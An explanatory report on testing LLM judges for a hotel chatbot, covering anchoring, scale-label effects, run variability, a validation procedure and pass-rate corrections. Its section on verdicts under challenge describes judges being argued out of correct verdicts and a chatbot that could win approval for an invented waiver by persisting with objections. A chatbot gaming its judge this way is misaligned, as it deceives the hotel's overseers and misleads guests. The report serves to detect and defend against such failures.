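DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, used a test of this kind on two small models that coach dental hygiene students. None of the five judges met their criterion for favouring its own family. They also found no favouritism towards Claude Sonnet 5, which had written the training data. But both coaches had learned from the same Claude-written examples, which may have made their writing more alike and a family preference harder to detect. No dental expert had graded the answers, so the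 study can't show whether the judges were accurate.

The hotel can reduce the risk by choosing a judge from a different model family than its chatbot. If it compares chatbots from several companies, it should check whether the ranking stays the same with judges from at least two of those companies.

### Earlier scores in the prompt

When a chatbot revises an answer, the system may send the judge the new version with the old score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested how the old score affects the new one. Eight judges scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note that called the text a revision and gave its attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was a random number below the pass mark of 4, so it contained no information about the text.

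Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw the note. The average drop was 0.71 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. Every earlier score was below the pass mark, so the experiment didn't test whether a high earlier score would raise the new one.

The same team tested GPT-4.1 on messages from a company's compliance system, which people had sorted into three categories. Of 222 messages that an older classifier had labelled wrongly, GPT-4.1 labelled 48 correctly without the old label and 25 with it, a drop of 48%. In another set, the researchers attached a wrong label to each message. GPT-4.1 had classified 167 of these messages correctly without the label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them (10.2%).

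A warning to ignore the earlier verdict worked in one test and failed in another. On the compliance messages, it reduced the estimated loss of accuracy to zero. On a summary scored from 0 to 5, the note lowered GPT-4.1's score by 0.46 points with the warning and by 0.43 without it. Step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63. Leaving earlier scores out of the prompt is simpler and safer.

### Labels and order of the score levels

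A five-level scale should work the same way whether its levels are labelled 1 to 5 or E to A. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, changed the labels but kept the descriptions of the levels. GPT-4o changed between 16% and 23% of its scores, depending on the dataset, when letters or Roman numerals replaced ordinary numbers. Most of the changes were probably by one level, since the average change was only slightly larger.

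Listing the levels from 5 down to 1 had a similar effect on GPT-4o, which changed 20% to 24% of its scores. Qwen3-8B changed up to 46%. The study doesn't report how many scores change when the same prompt runs twice, so some of these changes may be random variation.

The new labels had little effect on GPT-4o's accuracy. On one dataset, its rank correlation with human scores was 0.567 with ordinary numbers, 0.563 with letters and 0.575 with Roman numerals. These differences seem too small and inconsistent to support a general rule, although the researchers recommend trying unconventional labels. It is more useful to keep the labels and their order fixed for as long as scores need to be comparable.

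A change in scores can also be an improvement. Adding a reference answer with full marks changed about 45% of GPT-4o's scores and brought them closer to the human scores. Reference answers with lower marks moved some judges' scores towards those marks. If the hotel includes an example in its prompt, a full-mark example is the better choice.

### Changes between runs and versions

A language model can give different verdicts on the same input even with its temperature set to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness from its choice of words. Ayyagari showed this by having four judges running on Google's cloud platform repeat the same comparisons ten times. The chance that two runs gave different verdicts ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. Ayyagari suspects rounding differences and the way cloud services group requests, but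 the study doesn't establish the cause.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of 4.9% on the first benchmark understates how much its verdicts varied on close cases. Its verdict changed between runs on only 12.5% of comparisons, but on those, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. For example, if seven runs favor one answer and three favor the other, 7 × 3 = 21 of the 45 possible pairs of runs disagree, or 47%.

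Much of this variation averages out over hundreds of questions, and no chatbot's overall win or loss against the baseline changed between runs. The middle of the ranking was less stable, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, the top three chatbots changed in more than half of the pairs of runs. The limited number of questions mattered more than this variation. Even a perfectly repeatable judge would have left five to seven of the nine neighbouring pairs in the first benchmark's ranking too close to separate statistically.

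Like Peng and colleagues, Yang and colleagues found that repeated votes from one judge added little accuracy. The smallest judge Yang's team tested was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five.

A new version of a judge can give higher or lower scores overall than the old one, as Sunkavalli found with essays. On MT-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answers an average of 8.33 out of 10, compared with 7.64 from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 9.58 from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A newer version isn't necessarily more accurate either. Yang and colleagues found no statistically reliable gain from one MiniMax release to the next on any of their four datasets.

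### Verdicts under challenge

Some systems let a person or another model dispute a verdict. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested how nine judges respond to such disputes in tasks such as recognising unsafe or toxic text. The judges changed only 2% to 9% of their verdicts when the researchers repeated the question or made a trivial change to the prompt. They changed 25% to 71% when given scripted objections, and 62% to 91% when another model argued with them for up to ten turns.

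Where the correct label was known, 56% to 63% of the verdict changes under scripted objections were away from it, as were 70% of those under the arguing model. So when the objections changed a verdict, they usually made it worse. This doesn't necessarily mean that the judges were drawn to wrong answers, because if a judge starts out right on 65% of yes-or-no items, changing verdicts at random would make 65% of the changes wrong.

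The researchers deliberately chose borderline items. On an ordinary sample from one dataset, the rates under scripted objections were 5 to 13 percentage points lower, but the rate under the arguing model was about the same. A judge that grades each answer once and never receives a reply isn't exposed to this pressure. But answers can still be written to persuade a judge, so a high score is weaker evidence of quality when the developer has optimised the chatbot against that judge.

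If the hotel lets its chatbot appeal a failed answer, a fresh call to the judge should review the answer and the policy without seeing the chatbot's argument or the first verdict. Otherwise the chatbot could get an invented waiver approved just by continuing to object.

### A validation procedure

No single published test covers all these failures, but their methods can be combined. The hotel could test its judge in five steps:

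1. **Label real answers.** Two people independently mark about 200 real chatbot answers, with the policy in front of them and the judge's verdicts hidden. They settle disagreements by going back to the policy.
2. **Count both kinds of error.** The judge grades the same answers with the exact prompt, schema and settings it will use in practice. The hotel counts false passes and false fails separately.
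3. **Plant fabrications.** Someone takes 100 sound answers and adds one invented rule, fee or deadline to a copy of each. The judge grades both versions in separate calls.
4. **Repeat and vary.** The judge grades everything at least five times. It also grades some answers with harmless changes, such as extra length or a different order of criteria.
5. **Recheck after every change.** The hotel repeats the test whenever the model, prompt, criteria or policy changes.

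The hotel should use half of the labelled answers to improve the prompt and keep the other half for the final measurement. If it tunes the prompt on all of them, the measured accuracy will be too high.

The dataset's labels also need checking. When Li, Miao and colleagues had a person recheck 26 answers that both Jev and GPT-6 had apparently misjudged in a fact-checking dataset, the evidence contradicted or failed to support the label in 24 cases. Reviewers of such disagreements should not know which verdict came from the judge. They should also review some cases where the judge and the label agree, because otherwise corrections can only raise the judge's measured accuracy.

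Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *RubricCraft*, show why false passes and false failures should be counted separately. They compared two automatically written rubrics for grading spreadsheets. One passed 29.5% of 312 wrong spreadsheets and failed none of the 190 correct ones. The other passed 42.6% of the wrong spreadsheets and failed 2.6% of the correct ones. Nearly all of the difference was in false passes, so a test set with few wrong spreadsheets would have made the rubrics look almost equally good.

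The planted pairs show whether the fabrication itself changes the verdict. Suppose the 100 pairs come out like this:

| Sound original | Copy with a fabrication | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | 62 |
| Passes | Passes | 31 |
| Fails | Fails | 5 |
| Fails | Passes | 2 |

The judge failed 67 of the 100 fabricated copies. In five of those pairs it also failed the original, so the fabrication may not have been the reason. In the other 62 it failed only the fabricated copy, as it should have.

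Adding a third version of each answer, with a true detail from the policy about as long as the invented one, would make the test stronger. If the judge fails this version too, it is reacting to the addition rather than its falsehood, as GPT-4.1 did when it flagged real medical studies. If it marks the true version higher than the original for no good reason, it may be rewarding length. Planted errors can be easier or harder to notice than a chatbot's own, so they should only supplement the real answers.

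When the hotel changes the judge, it should run the old and new versions on the same labelled answers and look at the verdicts that differ. Suppose 30 of 200 verdicts change, 18 from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong. The hotel would need more labels before concluding that the new judge is better, because 30 coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time.

A test should also save the judge's raw output. In one of Yang and colleagues' experiments, debate between two judges appeared to raise accuracy by up to 32 percentage points. But the program had recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict, and it hadn't kept the original text. The researchers therefore couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

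### Correcting a pass rate

Once the hotel knows how often its judge makes each kind of error, it can estimate how many answers are really sound. Let p be the share of answers the judge passes, s the share of sound answers it passes, and f the share of unsound answers it fails. If t is the true share of sound answers, then

p = t × s + (1 − t) × (1 − f)

The first part is the sound answers that pass, and the second is the unsound answers that pass by mistake. Solving for t gives

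t = (p + f − 1) / (s + f − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 80% of all answers, and the validation showed that it passes 95% of sound answers and fails 60% of unsound ones. The true rate is then (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. For 1,000 answers, the expected numbers are:

| | Sound | Unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 691 | 109 | 800 |
| Judge fails | 36 | 164 | 200 |
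| Total | 727 | 273 | 1,000 |

About 14% of the answers that pass (109 of 800) are unsound. The correction improves the overall estimate, but it can't identify which answers are unsound.

The estimate is only as good as the two error rates, which come from a limited number of human labels. If people labelled n₁ sound and n₂ unsound answers, and the judge graded N answers in total, the standard error is approximately

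√[p(1 − p)/N + t² × s(1 − s)/n₁ + (1 − t)² × f(1 − f)/n₂] / (s + f − 1)

The division by 0.55 nearly doubles every source of uncertainty. With 1,000 graded answers, the rough 95% ranges are:

| Labelled answers | Range for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 25 sound and 25 unsound | 57% to 88% |
| 100 sound and 100 unsound | 64% to 81% |
| 400 sound and 400 unsound | 67% to 79% |

Without the correction, the hotel might report 80%, plus or minus 2.5 percentage points. That range looks precise but misses the true rate.

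The formula also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new answers as on the labelled ones. A new version of the chatbot may invent details that are harder to spot, which would lower f. A change in error rates sometimes shows up as an impossible result. For example, if the judge passed 97% of a later batch, the formula would give a true rate of 104%. If s + f is close to 1, the judge is hardly better than guessing, and no correction can recover the true rate from its pass rate.

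When the hotel can label new answers for each batch, it can often get a more precise estimate by having staff check 100 randomly chosen passes and 100 randomly chosen fails. Suppose the judge passed 80% of the batch, and staff find that 86 of the passes and 18 of the fails are sound. The estimate is 0.80 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.18 = 72%, with a range of about 6 points either side, compared with about 9 for the formula with the same number of labels. This method also doesn't assume that the judge's error rates have stayed the same.

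### When to send a case to a person

Whether an answer deserves a person's time depends on the chance that the verdict is wrong and on what the error would cost. Reviewing it is worthwhile if

chance of an error × cost of the error > cost of the review

If honouring an invented waiver costs the hotel $150 and reading an answer costs $2, staff should read any passed answer that has more than a 1.3% chance of containing such a waiver. Staff should therefore review answers that promise money or an exception to the rules even when the judge seems reliable, but they needn't review an answer just to catch an awkward greeting.

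The hotel also needs a way to recognise doubtful verdicts. *Jagged Judges* compared three signals for predicting which verdicts would change under challenge. Disagreement among the nine judges was the best predictor, with an average correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.42 for disagreement between repeated runs of one judge and 0.37 for sensitivity to the order of arguments. A second judge from another family is therefore likely to be better at flagging doubtful verdicts than a second run of the first judge. These correlations concern unstable verdicts, though, and a stable verdict can still be wrong.

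A judge's stated confidence can also help decide which verdicts need a second check. Li, Miao and colleagues accepted Jev's verdict when its confidence was high and passed the rest of the cases to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs, this sent 31% of the cases to GPT-6. It cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 alone and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate. On two harder sets, 74% of the cases went to GPT-6. The hotel could use the same method to choose which answers staff should review, but the study didn't test human reviewers.

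The confidence threshold has to come from labelled examples of the same kind of task. With about 100 labels, choosing the threshold that looked best carried a 45% risk of losing more than two points of accuracy. A more cautious rule that allowed for the small sample cut that risk to about 5%.

A judge's confidence doesn't help when the judge lacks the evidence to decide. Jev and two GPT models matched human labels on fabrication only 54% to 56% of the time when grading general chatbot answers without reference material, yet their average confidence was between 91% and 96%. A judge without the hotel's policy could be just as confident about an invented deadline, so the hotel would never send that answer to a person.

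Staff should therefore also read a random sample of confident passes. The sample has to be fairly large to detect rare errors. If 1% of the passed answers contain a fabrication, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no fabrications. If staff read 300 and find none, the hotel can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.
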